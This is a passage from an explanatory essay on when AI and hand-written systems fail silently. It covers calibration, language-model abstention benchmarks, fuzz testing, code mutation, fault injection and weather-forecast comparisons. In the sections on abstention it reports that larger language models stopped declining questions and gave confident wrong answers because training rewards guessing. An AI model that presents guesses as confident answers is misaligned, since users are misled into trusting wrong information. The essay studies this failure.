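The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of answers in each group, is 5.7 points. In the top group, a user who trusted the stated confidence would expect 15 mistakes but get 50.

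A low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful warnings. If a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time and assigns 80 per cent confidence to every answer, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

The usual way to correct poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number. The developer chooses the number that best matches confidence to accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training. Dividing the scores 3, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the confidence in "cat" from 84.4 to 62.9 per cent. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the network still gives the same answer.

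### Confidence under increasing shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether classifiers stay calibrated when the data change. They trained classifiers on images, text and advertising clicks, then made the inputs steadily less like the training data. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, each at five strengths.

With every method tested, the confidence estimates got worse as the shift grew, so users could not count on confidence falling in step with accuracy to warn them that the classifier was failing. Temperature scaling worked well on the original data and under slight shifts, but its calibration error rose significantly under strong ones. On the advertising data, where the researchers replaced more and more of the categories with random ones, it made the probabilities worse than no correction. The developer chooses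 the temperature to fit the original conditions, and choosing a new one requires labelled examples from the new conditions.

Ensembles did best overall. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starting weights. If one network gives "cat" 95 per cent and another gives "dog" 95 per cent, the average for each is about 50 per cent, so their disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence and gives a visible warning. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve results under medium or strong shifts, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from size.

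Disagreement among an ensemble's members gives no warning when they all make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks to resist adversarial examples, but the networks still failed together most of the time.

### Inputs that belong to no class

Some inputs have no right answer among a classifier's options. A developer can try to catch them with a threshold, for example by sending an input to a person whenever the classifier spreads its probability too widely over the classes.

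In a test of this approach, Ovadia and colleagues trained a text classifier on ten of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup messages. It correctly classified 95.5 per cent of new messages about those ten. They then gave it messages about the other ten topics and text from an unrelated collection, for which every label it could give was wrong. Most methods spread their probabilities most widely on the unrelated text, so a threshold could catch much of it. On the other newsgroup topics, which are closer to the training data, only ensembles consistently spread their probabilities more widely than on familiar messages.

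Even very unfamiliar inputs can escape detection. With most methods, digit classifiers were highly confident in the labels they gave to images that contained no digits. The best method varied with the task. One that treats each weight as a range of possible values gave the best warnings on digits but was hard to get working on larger problems.

Some detectors learn from examples of unfamiliar inputs or add a "none of the above" class. Both approaches need examples of inputs the classifier might encounter, but a new disease or scanner may resemble none of them. Detection is also a problem outside images and text. *Trust Issues* (2020) reports that uncertainty estimates do not reliably identify unfamiliar records in medical tables.

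A good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one input in 100 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of normal inputs. For every 10,000 inputs, it raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Staff who check the alarms will find an unfamiliar input only about 15 per cent of the time and may stop checking.

Language models have an advantage over ordinary classifiers here, because they can decline a question in words. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested whether they do so when asked about terms and entities that do not exist. An invented term can look much like a real one, so the test inputs are close to the training data. Six open models made something up 33.4 per cent of the time on average when asked what an invented concept means, but wrongly treated it as real only 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether it exists. In many cases,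 then, a model could have given a warning but did so only when the user asked whether the concept was real.

The rate of invented answers ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3. But the models that most often declined to answer about invented concepts also tended to decline more often about real ones, so part of their advantage was general caution.

### When models stopped declining

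Early language models often failed in obvious ways. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tracked this across 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They tested the models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information, wording each question 15 ways. They sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers were refusals, evasions and text that did not answer the question.

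Larger models, and models trained further to follow instructions, gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, often giving wrong answers instead. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. The models did not reliably decline more often on harder questions, where they were more likely to be wrong. With few exceptions, such as GPT-4 on easier science questions, Zhou and colleagues found that models made mistakes at every level of difficulty, even the lowest.

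The loss of avoidance is only partly a loss of caution, because much of what the early models produced was text that could not count as an answer. A user could tell from this nonsense that something had gone wrong, but the early models were not recognising their limits. When later models avoided a question, they more often admitted that they didn't know. The study also left out models that use tools or elaborate reasoning, and its newest models date from 2023. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined short factual questions more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*.

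### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models give confident false answers because training and testing reward guessing. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, but some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern that it could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

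Later training could teach the model to decline these questions. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine scored answers only as right or wrong, and one could give some credit for "I don't know".

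They propose to state a confidence target *t* in each question and to set the penalty for a wrong answer accordingly:

expected score for answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is right, and declining scores zero. Answering has a positive expected score only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target *t* of 90 per cent, a mistake loses nine points. At 95 per cent confidence, the expected score for answering is half a point. At 80 per cent it is minus one point, so the model should decline.

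Training experiments support the claim that rewards affect whether a model declines to answer. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only right answers improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. When wrong answers were also penalised, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, models often learned to decline everything. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time averages −0.4 per answer, so early in training it scores higher by declining than by attempting questions it might learn to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could reduce wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

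The same kind of training can make a model's stated probabilities less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training and less so after reinforcement learning. Users can sometimes still get a warning by repeating a question. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. The disagreement showed that the model was guessing, which would not have been clear from any one answer.

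### Current models decline more often

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows how much abstention can change the error rate. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined 52 per cent. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many mistakes.

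Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that penalises such mistakes. It gives models 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software, with instructions to answer only if they are confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A second measure, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best score was 4.8.

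The best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard had reached 44 by September 2026 on the original questions. A month later, the company removed questions that had become too easy. The table combines Jackson and colleagues' result for GPT-5 with later ones, including a score for GPT-5.5 taken from the leaderboard at an earlier date and the newest scores from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Some figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded scores. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

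| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Chance that an answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 49% | 81% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Original | 57% | 37% | 86% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 73% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Version 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Version 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 because it knew more, not because it declined more readily. Its hallucination rate was in fact slightly higher. Gemini 4 Carbon knew less than Claude Fable 5.1, but it gave a wrong answer to only about one question in 20, and when it did answer, it was right about 93 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that silent failure on factual questions is avoidable in large networks.

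A low hallucination rate does not prove good judgement on its own, since a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original questions in September 2026, at 1 per cent. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of its questions, which limits their usefulness. Gemini 4 Carbon's result is impressive because it combines a low hallucination rate with a high share of right answers.

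Abstention tests check whether a model declines at the right times. They don't show whether, for example, the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. AA-Omniscience also uses short questions with definite answers and explicitly invites models to decline, so its results may not apply to a long report or a piece of software, where one wrong detail can appear among hundreds of correct ones.

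### Three reasons why failures are hard to see

A failure may be hard to see because the system gives no signal. Better calibration and well-judged abstention can provide one. If a model's confidence is accurate, a hospital can have a doctor check every answer with confidence below 90 per cent. A language model that declines a question gives its user a reason to look elsewhere.

A failure may also be hard to see because the wrong output looks plausible. Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct. The participants, mostly non-experts, often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they recognised as difficult. They reliably caught mistakes only in easy additions and in a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer is simple. People can use calibrated confidence to decide which answers to check, although the wrong ones will look just as plausible.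 That helps only if they have the time and skill to check, which a driver may not have when a warning comes late. Some errors will also escape the warning, because one in 20 answers with a well-calibrated confidence of 95 per cent is wrong.

Finally, a failure may be hard to predict because nobody can list in advance the conditions that cause it. MYCIN had a fixed vocabulary, so it could flag the name of a new bacterium as unknown, but a trained network has no such list of what it covers. In principle, a network whose confidence was accurate on every input would not need a list, but developers can check calibration only under conditions for which they have labelled data.

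Shortcuts make this problem worse. Suppose the network that used backgrounds to distinguish cows from camels assigns 95 per cent confidence to every answer. Where the background matches the animal 95 per cent of the time, the network is perfectly calibrated. Where it matches only half the time, accuracy falls to 50 per cent, but confidence stays at 95 per cent because every picture still has a clear background. An ensemble whose members all use the background would be just as confident. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might not react either, since the training data included plenty of cows and plenty of sand, and only the combination is rare. Labelled pictures from the new place would reveal the problem, but someone would have to think to collect them.

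## How hand-written programs fail when tested the same way

Hand-written programs, unlike neural networks, have a reputation for stopping at the smallest fault. Experimenters can check this with the methods they use on networks: feeding a program random input, changing its code at random, or flipping bits in the hardware while it runs.

### Random characters

Fuzz testing, which gives programs random input, began when a researcher was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm. The rain added stray characters to what he typed. He expected these to garble his commands, but was surprised that they also crashed programs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) studied this by feeding streams of up to 100,000 random characters to 88 standard Unix programs, including editors, compilers and document formatters. (Barton Miller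 is not the Miller of *Accuracy on the Line*.) On the six systems they tested fully, between 24.5 and 33.3 per cent of the programs crashed or hung (stopped responding).

One common cause was a loop like this one, simplified from a program that tidies up code:

```
while ((c = next_character()) != closing_mark) {
    text[j] = c;
    j = j + 1;
}
```

The loop copies characters into `text` until it reaches a closing mark. Suppose the programmer reserved space for 200 characters. Normal input always reaches a closing mark within that limit, but random input may run for thousands of characters without one. The program is brittle because the first 200 characters do no harm and the next one overwrites memory that holds something else.

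A program may crash long after the damage occurs, or not at all. When one program followed a pointer (a stored memory address) that was wrongly set to zero, a Sun computer stopped it at once. A VAX computer let it read the value at address zero, and the program crashed only when it used that value as another address.

Thirty years later, Miller, Zhang and Heymann repeated the experiment with much larger inputs in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021). On Linux, 12 per cent of the programs failed, compared with 16 per cent on macOS and 19 per cent on FreeBSD. They also tested 14 programs rewritten in Rust, a newer language designed to prevent errors like the one in the loop. Three hung and none crashed, although these were among the simpler programs.

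These percentages are not comparable to image classifiers' error rates, because a program counted as a failure if any of its tests crashed or hung it. A program that fails on 5 per cent of random inputs has a 46 per cent chance of failing at least once in twelve tests. Random characters are also a far greater disturbance than a little noise in a photograph. They are closer to the pure static that ResNet-152 classified as a "bottle". Some programs did better than that by rejecting the input with an error message. But Miller and his colleagues counted every normal exit as a success without checking the output, so some of the programs that passed may have failed silently.

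Chosen input also does more harm than random input to hand-written programs. Random testing found that typing `!o%8f` crashed one version of a popular command shell. Once the researchers understood why, they wrote a longer string that made most versions of the shell print spaces endlessly. An attacker can do worse by choosing the characters that overflow a block of memory. The Internet worm of 1988 entered computers partly through an input routine that didn't check the length of what it read.

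### Random changes to the code

Removing connections from a network corresponds roughly to changing lines of a program. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made thousands of variants of 22 programs, each with one random change. They copied a piece of code to another place, deleted it, or swapped it with another piece, then ran the program's tests. On average, 36.8 per cent of the variants passed every test. The lowest figure for any program was 21.2 per cent.

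Their example of a harmless change comes from quicksort, a method that splits a list in two and then sorts each part:

```
quick(left, r);
quick(l, right);
```

If a random change swaps the lines that sort the left and right parts of a list, the program sorts the right part first, and the list still comes out in order. Other harmless changes repeat a calculation or delete a value that the program would have overwritten anyway.

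Schulte and colleagues took several precautions against the possibility that the tests were too weak to detect the damage. They changed only code that the tests ran, and counted variants that compiled to the same instructions only once. They also included four sorting programs whose tests covered every instruction, and an average of 26.7 per cent of the variants of these programs still passed. They examined 35 passing variants of one of them, bubble sort, by hand, and all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve differed from the original only in the spacing of the output.

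The objection is stronger for the larger programs. The average for the 14 ordinary software projects was 43.7 per cent, but their tests usually ran less than half of the code. For an audio encoder, 22.1 per cent of changes to the compiled instructions passed one set of tests and 72.3 per cent passed another. The sorting programs are therefore better evidence. About a quarter of random changes to a small, thoroughly tested program are harmless, far more than the reputation of such programs for fragility would suggest.

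A deliberately poor test of bubble sort checked only that the program compiled and ran without crashing, and 84.8 per cent of variants passed. Only about 27 per cent passed when the test also checked the output. So roughly 58 per cent of the variants failed silently, running to the end but giving a wrong answer, and only 15 per cent crashed or did not compile.

Programs do not tolerate repeated damage well. If each change independently has a 36.8 per cent chance of being harmless, a program still works after two changes 14 per cent of the time, after three changes 5 per cent of the time, and after ten changes about once in 22,000 attempts. Schulte and colleagues reached versions of another sorting program that were 250 changes away from the original, but they discarded every variant that failed a test along the way, a process that resembles pruning a network.

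### Errors that disappear before the output

Changing a number while a program runs can also have no effect. Here is a program that calculates a delivery charge:

```
total = price * quantity
if total > 100:
    delivery = 0
else:
    delivery = 5
```

Delivery is free when the total is above 100. If a customer buys three items at 60, a fault that adds one to the total changes it from 180 to 181, and delivery is still free. But if the correct total is exactly 100, the same fault wrongly removes the whole delivery charge. Similarly, a small error in a classifier's computation changes its answer only if it moves the result across the decision boundary.

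Long calculations give an error more chances to disappear. If each step has a 20 per cent chance of removing the error, it survives ten steps about 11 per cent of the time and 30 steps about once in 800. Shape of Code's *percolation of the impact of coding mistakes through a program* (2023) describes work by Langdon, Al-Subaihin and Clark, who tracked such errors through nested calculations. It reports that adding one to an intermediate result often leaves a program's output unchanged. The errors that Huang and colleagues introduced into the early layers of language models mostly faded in a similar way.

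In *Software is Not Fragile*, Langdon and Petke (2017) report trying every simple change to the executed code of several programs. Up to 89 per cent of the variants that compiled ran without error, and a few were improvements. This figure excludes changes that the compiler rejected, which Schulte and colleagues counted as failures.

### Flipped bits

Engineers who study hardware faults flip bits while an ordinary program runs and record what happens. *FastFlip* (2024) describes much the same outcomes as Chai and colleagues recorded for language models: no effect, a crash or an endless run, or a changed output with no error reported, which engineers call silent data corruption.

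The shares vary greatly with where the fault occurs. *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs* (2023) gives averages for programs that do several things at once. Its faults include flipped bits and software errors, such as two parts running in the wrong order. *Understanding Soft Errors in Uncore Components* (2015) reports faults in parts of a chip outside the processor core. The table shows its result for one program with faults in the cache, a small, fast memory. The last row shows the result of the random changes to bubble sort for comparison.

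| Disturbance | Correct result | Crash or hang | Silent wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in programs that do several things at once | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Faults in a chip's cache, one program | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| Random changes to bubble sort's code | About 27% | About 15%, including failure to compile | About 58% |

The cache faults were mostly harmless, presumably because many of the affected bits held data the program never used again. Schulte and colleagues, by contrast, changed only instructions the program was going to run.

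Silent errors can be common in hardware tests too. *PRESAGE* (2016) reports 200,000 experiments with faults in the calculation of memory addresses. Without protection, 2.3 to 43.6 per cent of runs ended in silent corruption, depending on the test. A wrong address often crashes a program, but if it points to memory the program is allowed to use, the program reads the wrong number.

*Hardware Versus Software Fault Injection of Modern Undervolted SRAMs* (2019) reports that crashes become more likely than silent errors as faults accumulate. Chai and colleagues saw the same pattern. How a program fails can also depend on who made the chip it runs on. *BitIR* (2026) compares graphics processors and reports that faults made programs hang in 7.1 per cent of runs on Intel's chips, 0.5 per cent on NVIDIA's and 0.2 per cent on AMD's. For one program, faults that stopped it on NVIDIA's chips let it finish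 with a corrupted result on Intel's and AMD's.

### Ignoring the error

If a program crashes because it tries to write outside its memory, one possible remedy is to ignore the write. Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004) tested this idea in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*. Their compiler added a check to every memory access. The check discarded writes to invalid addresses and returned made-up values for reads from them, so the program carried on.

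Suppose a server has room for an eight-letter name and receives one with twelve letters. An unprotected program writes the last four letters over whatever comes next in memory. A program with ordinary safety checks stops. A program using the method of Rinard and colleagues drops the extra letters, probably fails to find the user, and goes on to the next request. They applied the method to several widely used servers, which kept working and resisted known attacks that exploit memory errors.

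This works well for servers because each request is largely separate, so a mistake in one seldom affects the next. Like the damaged Jets and Sharks network's guess about Lance's trade, the made-up values keep the system going but may be wrong. That risk is usually acceptable in a web server but not in a program that calculates drug doses, because a dose based on a made-up number looks like any other dose.

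### What a crash is good for

Programmers often make a program stop on purpose. An assertion stops the program if a condition that must be true at a certain point is false. An exception interrupts the normal sequence of steps and passes control to code written for that kind of error, or ends the program if no such code exists. A type check rejects operations that make no sense, such as multiplying a name by a price, often before the program runs.

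The fuzz tests of 2020 show what can happen without such a check. The program flex counts opening and closing brackets, roughly as follows:

```
assert(open > 0);
open = open - 1;
```

The first line is an assertion that should stop the program when a closing bracket has no partner, but on the system where flex failed, it had been defined to do nothing. The program therefore subtracted one from zero. Because the variable cannot hold negative numbers, the result was the largest number it can hold. Miller and colleagues write that the program "silently continues", and it crashed later. A working assertion would also have stopped flex, but at the faulty step, before the program could use the wrong number.

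When a program visibly stops, other software can take over. *FastFlip* notes that checkpoints, which are saved copies of a program's state, can deal with crashes and endless runs. After silent corruption, nothing triggers a return to the checkpoint. In *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004) note that restarting fixes many failures of large internet systems even when nobody knows the cause, and they propose restarting small components instead of the whole system so that recovery disrupts less of it. *PRESAGE* goes further and changes programs so that many faults crash them instead of silently corrupting the result, which makes sense only if crashing is not the worst way to fail.

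Designers also choose how much of a program an error stops. If an exception ends only the request that caused it, a server that receives ten faulty requests among 1,000 can still answer the other 990. As the share of faulty requests grows, the share it answers falls gradually, even though each request either succeeds or fails. If the exception ends the server process instead, one faulty request stops the whole server, which can lead to a large outage when many machines run the same software.

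A badly designed error check can be worse than none. When a Unix program for converting units detected an arithmetic error, it added one to an error count and returned to the faulty calculation, which failed again, so the program looped forever.

### Rules that fall back gradually

Expert systems can also degrade gradually if their designers provide for it. One method is to arrange rules from specific to general, so that a default applies when nothing better does:

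```
if the manual covers this fault: follow the manual
else if the device has a fuse: check the fuse
else: switch it off and on again
```

If someone deletes the first rule, the program gives vaguer advice instead of none. This is a crude version of the layers of general knowledge that Lenat and Feigenbaum found in human engineers. But someone has to write each layer, and the last rule applies to every device, including one that is dangerous to switch back on.

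Another method is to attach a number to each rule that shows how strongly its evidence supports the conclusion. MYCIN called these numbers certainty factors. When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties *a* and *b*, it combined them as follows:

combined certainty = *a* + *b* × (1 − *a*)

Rules with certainties of 0.6 and 0.5 give a combined certainty of 0.8, and a third rule with 0.4 raises this to 0.88. If the laboratory loses the test result that the third rule needs, the certainty falls back to 0.8. If it also loses the result for the second rule, the certainty falls to 0.6, but the program still names the same organism. The program therefore degrades gracefully under poor input, even though McCarthy used it as an example of brittleness. Graceful degradation of this kind would not have helped the patient with cholera, because the evidence for the bacterium was complete.

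Hand-designed methods can also tolerate damaged parts. *Loopy Belief Propagation as a Basis for Communication in Sensor Networks* (2012) tests a method in which sensors estimate probabilities and pass them to their neighbours. When two sensors failed, only the sensors directly connected to them, about 12 per cent of the network, made errors. The rest got the information by other routes. The method was not trained on examples, but its tolerance comes from redundancy, as a neural network's does.

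### How much of the contrast survives

A typical program has no spare copies of its instructions, so a handful of random changes will usually ruin it, while a large network can often lose many random connections with little effect. Advocates of neural networks were right about this difference, but they were wrong that a program fails at the first fault. A quarter or more of single changes to the code do no harm, and most bit flips in running programs have no effect on the result.

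Hand-written programs also fail visibly only some of the time. They stop where a programmer or the machine has put a check, but elsewhere they can produce wrong answers without warning, just as a classifier can. However, programmers can add checks at particular places and know exactly which condition each one tests, which is much harder to do inside a trained network. They can also trace failures to their causes. In the 2020 study, Miller and colleagues examined the source code of every program that failed and found the reason, often a single missing comparison. Some of those mistakes had been there since 1994, even though programmers could have found them by looking.

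## Direct comparisons of learned and hand-written systems

To find out whether neural networks or hand-written programs are more brittle, researchers have to test both on the same task under the same stress. Few studies do this, and the most informative ones are about weather.

### Decision trees and networks on faulty data

In *Symbolic and Neural Learning Algorithms*, Shavlik, Mooney and Towell (1991) compared ID3, a symbolic program, with two kinds of neural network, one with a hidden layer and one without (a perceptron). ID3 produces a decision tree, which classifies a case by checking one feature at a time. They tested the systems on diagnosing soybean diseases, hearing disorders and heart disease, judging chess endgames, and determining how to pronounce letters in English words.

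On clean data, average accuracy was 82.2 per cent for the network with a hidden layer, 78.5 for ID3 and 73.8 for the perceptron. Shavlik and colleagues then replaced a growing share of the feature values and category labels with random wrong ones. The hidden-layer network did best on soybeans and chess, and ID3 did best on hearing disorders. On the other two tasks, the accuracy of the hidden-layer network and ID3 declined at about the same rate. The network had a clearer advantage when values were missing. When the researchers removed whole features, the network and ID3 did equally well, and losing half the features did little harm to either. The perceptron's accuracy fell more steeply once many features were gone.

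Shavlik and colleagues attribute the network's small advantage to the way it combines evidence. Suppose any one of five features is enough to tell two categories apart, and noise independently makes each feature's value wrong 10 per cent of the time. A decision tree that tests only one feature is then wrong 10 per cent of the time. A majority vote of all five is wrong only when at least three values are wrong, or about 0.9 per cent of the time.

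The study also produced an example of the combinatorial explosion that McClelland and colleagues had predicted in 1986 for conventional programs with faulty input. When a value was missing, ID3 followed every branch that the value might have selected and combined the results. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of missing values, and the method was too slow to use on the pronunciation data. For that data, Shavlik and colleagues replaced missing values with the most common value, which had reduced accuracy only slightly on the other tasks.

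For the pronunciation task, a distributed representation described each sound with 26 shared output units instead of giving every sound its own unit. This raised the network's accuracy on clean data from 63 to 72 per cent. But with 10 per cent noise in a smaller set of the same data, three of these networks that differed only in their random starting weights scored from 27 to 44 per cent.

The comparison is limited because ID3, though symbolic, learned its rules from the same examples as the networks. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when a human expert leaves something out of hand-written rules. The test data also had the same kind and amount of corruption as the training data, so the experiment measured how well each method learns from bad data rather than how a finished system performs when conditions get worse. Both systems always named a category, so neither could give any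 warning of a mistake.

### Two ways to forecast the weather

Weather forecasting is a much better test, because hand-written code and neural networks now predict the same events from similar starting data, and anyone can check both forecasts against the actual weather. A physics-based program divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how each will change, using equations for motion, heat and moisture written by people. A neural network learns from decades of past weather, without those equations, to predict the atmosphere's state some hours ahead from its current state. It repeats this step to forecast further ahead.

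The neural networks depend partly on physics-based models. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and most start each forecast from an analysis made with such a model.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested both kinds on weather more extreme than anything in the training data. They had released a first version of the study in 2025. The physics-based program was HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and the main networks were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. A record was a value beyond everything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The year 2020 supplied 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. (One heatwave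 can supply many, since each map cell and time counts separately.)

Over all the weather of 2020, all three networks beat HRES on wind speed at nearly every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead or less.

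The networks' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. The networks forecast temperatures that were too low during record heat and too high during record cold, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near past extremes. If a network never forecasts above an old record of 38 °C, it is off by one degree when the temperature reaches 39 °C and by five when it reaches 43 °C. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but by much less, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

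This is graceful degradation, but the failure is silent, because a forecast of 38 °C looks normal to an official deciding whether to issue a heat warning. Comparing several networks would not help much to reveal the error, since they tended to make errors on the same events.

Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is that networks interpolate between past weather patterns, while the equations in HRES also hold for conditions that have never occurred. This explanation fits the pattern of errors, but the two kinds of system differ in other ways that affect their forecasts of extremes.

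### Does a forecast have to be an average?

Scoring forecasts only on days when a record fell can mislead, because a forecaster who predicted a record every day would score very well on those days. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted false alarms and repeated the comparison on cases where both systems had forecast a record, and HRES still performed better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the two kinds of forecast serve different purposes. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance of 34 °C and a 30 per cent chance of 40 °C, and that the record is 38 °C. Networks like GraphCast are trained to minimise squared error, which here means forecasting the average, 35.8 °C. Such a network will never forecast a record in this situation, although one occurs three times in ten. HRES calculates a single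 possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 40 °C.

This explains why the networks predicted too few records, but not why their errors on record days were larger. On a day that reaches 40 °C, the average is off by 4.2 degrees. A single forecast that gets the hot outcome by chance is exactly right 30 per cent of the time and off by six degrees otherwise. Its root mean square error, the measure Zhang and colleagues used, is 5.0 degrees, which is worse than the average's. HRES can beat an accurate average only if it is better than chance at picking the outcome that occurs, or if its forecasts tend to be too warm.

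Wessel and colleagues' data also support this objection. On record days, HRES was above the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80 per cent of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. A tendency to run hot would be a flaw, but it would look like skill on record days. The false-alarm tests suggest that this tendency does not fully explain the 2026 result, so the objection weakens the result but does not overturn it.

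### Comparing whole ensembles

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles. In forecasting, an ensemble is a set of alternative forecasts for the same period, and forecasters use the share that predict an event as its probability. They compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two networks that produce ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on temperatures over land in 2022. They also tested ECMWF's ensemble after a standard statistical correction, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

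| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Error of the ensemble average on records | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1 °C | 1.48 |
| ECMWF with correction | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9 °C | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9 °C | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9 °C | about 0.97 |

The ranges cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead, and the last column is for three days. Here the physics-based system, ECMWF's ensemble, fails without warning. In about two record cases out of five, none of its 50 members reached the observed temperature. For London on 19 July 2022, for example, all the systems gave similar forecasts four and a half days ahead. As the day approached, ECMWF's members converged on temperatures that were too low, so the forecast uncertainty shrank even though the forecast was wrong. At 36 and 12 hours ahead,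 every member was too low. The networks, especially WeatherGen, continued to assign a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

The correction reduced complete misses to about the networks' level, so much of the physics-based ensemble's weakness was a regular bias that a simple formula could remove. But the corrected ensemble then predicted too many records. On a score that combines hits, misses and false alarms, its forecasts three days ahead were 14 per cent better than the raw ensemble's. WeatherGen's were 21 per cent better than the raw ensemble's, and WeatherNext 2's were 24 per cent better.

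The result depends partly on which reference data the forecasts are compared with. The table uses ECMWF's operational analysis, on which the two networks had trained. Measured against ERA5, the networks lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble predicted records better at some times of day. The two reference datasets contain 795,818 and 622,799 record cases for the year, but only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues therefore also compared the forecasts with readings from 5,778 weather stations, and the networks again did better. Even so, 50 to 52 per cent of the station records were above every member of the networks' ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for ECMWF's ensemble.

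This evidence covers only one variable in one year, and Wessel and colleagues accept that networks may still have trouble extrapolating. Still, a network that produces good probability forecasts can provide the warning that a single smoothed forecast omits.

### A network that had never seen a major hurricane

A local record is a weak test of extrapolation, because a temperature that is unheard of in London is ordinary in Madrid, and the network has trained on both. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, made sure that their test events were new by removing similar ones from the training data. (A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.)

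They used FourCastNet, a network that is comparatively cheap to train, and measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. The experiment had these steps:

1. Train five networks on all the data from 1979 to 2015.
2. Train five more without any moment at which pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removes a quarter of the data and roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5, the strongest three of the five categories.
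3. As a control, train another five with a random quarter of the data removed but every strong storm kept.
4. Test them all on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5.

The networks trained on all the data and the control networks both forecast the storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong storms tracked the intensification for about a day, until the pressure neared 988 hPa. The forecast intensification then slowed sharply, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast started with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

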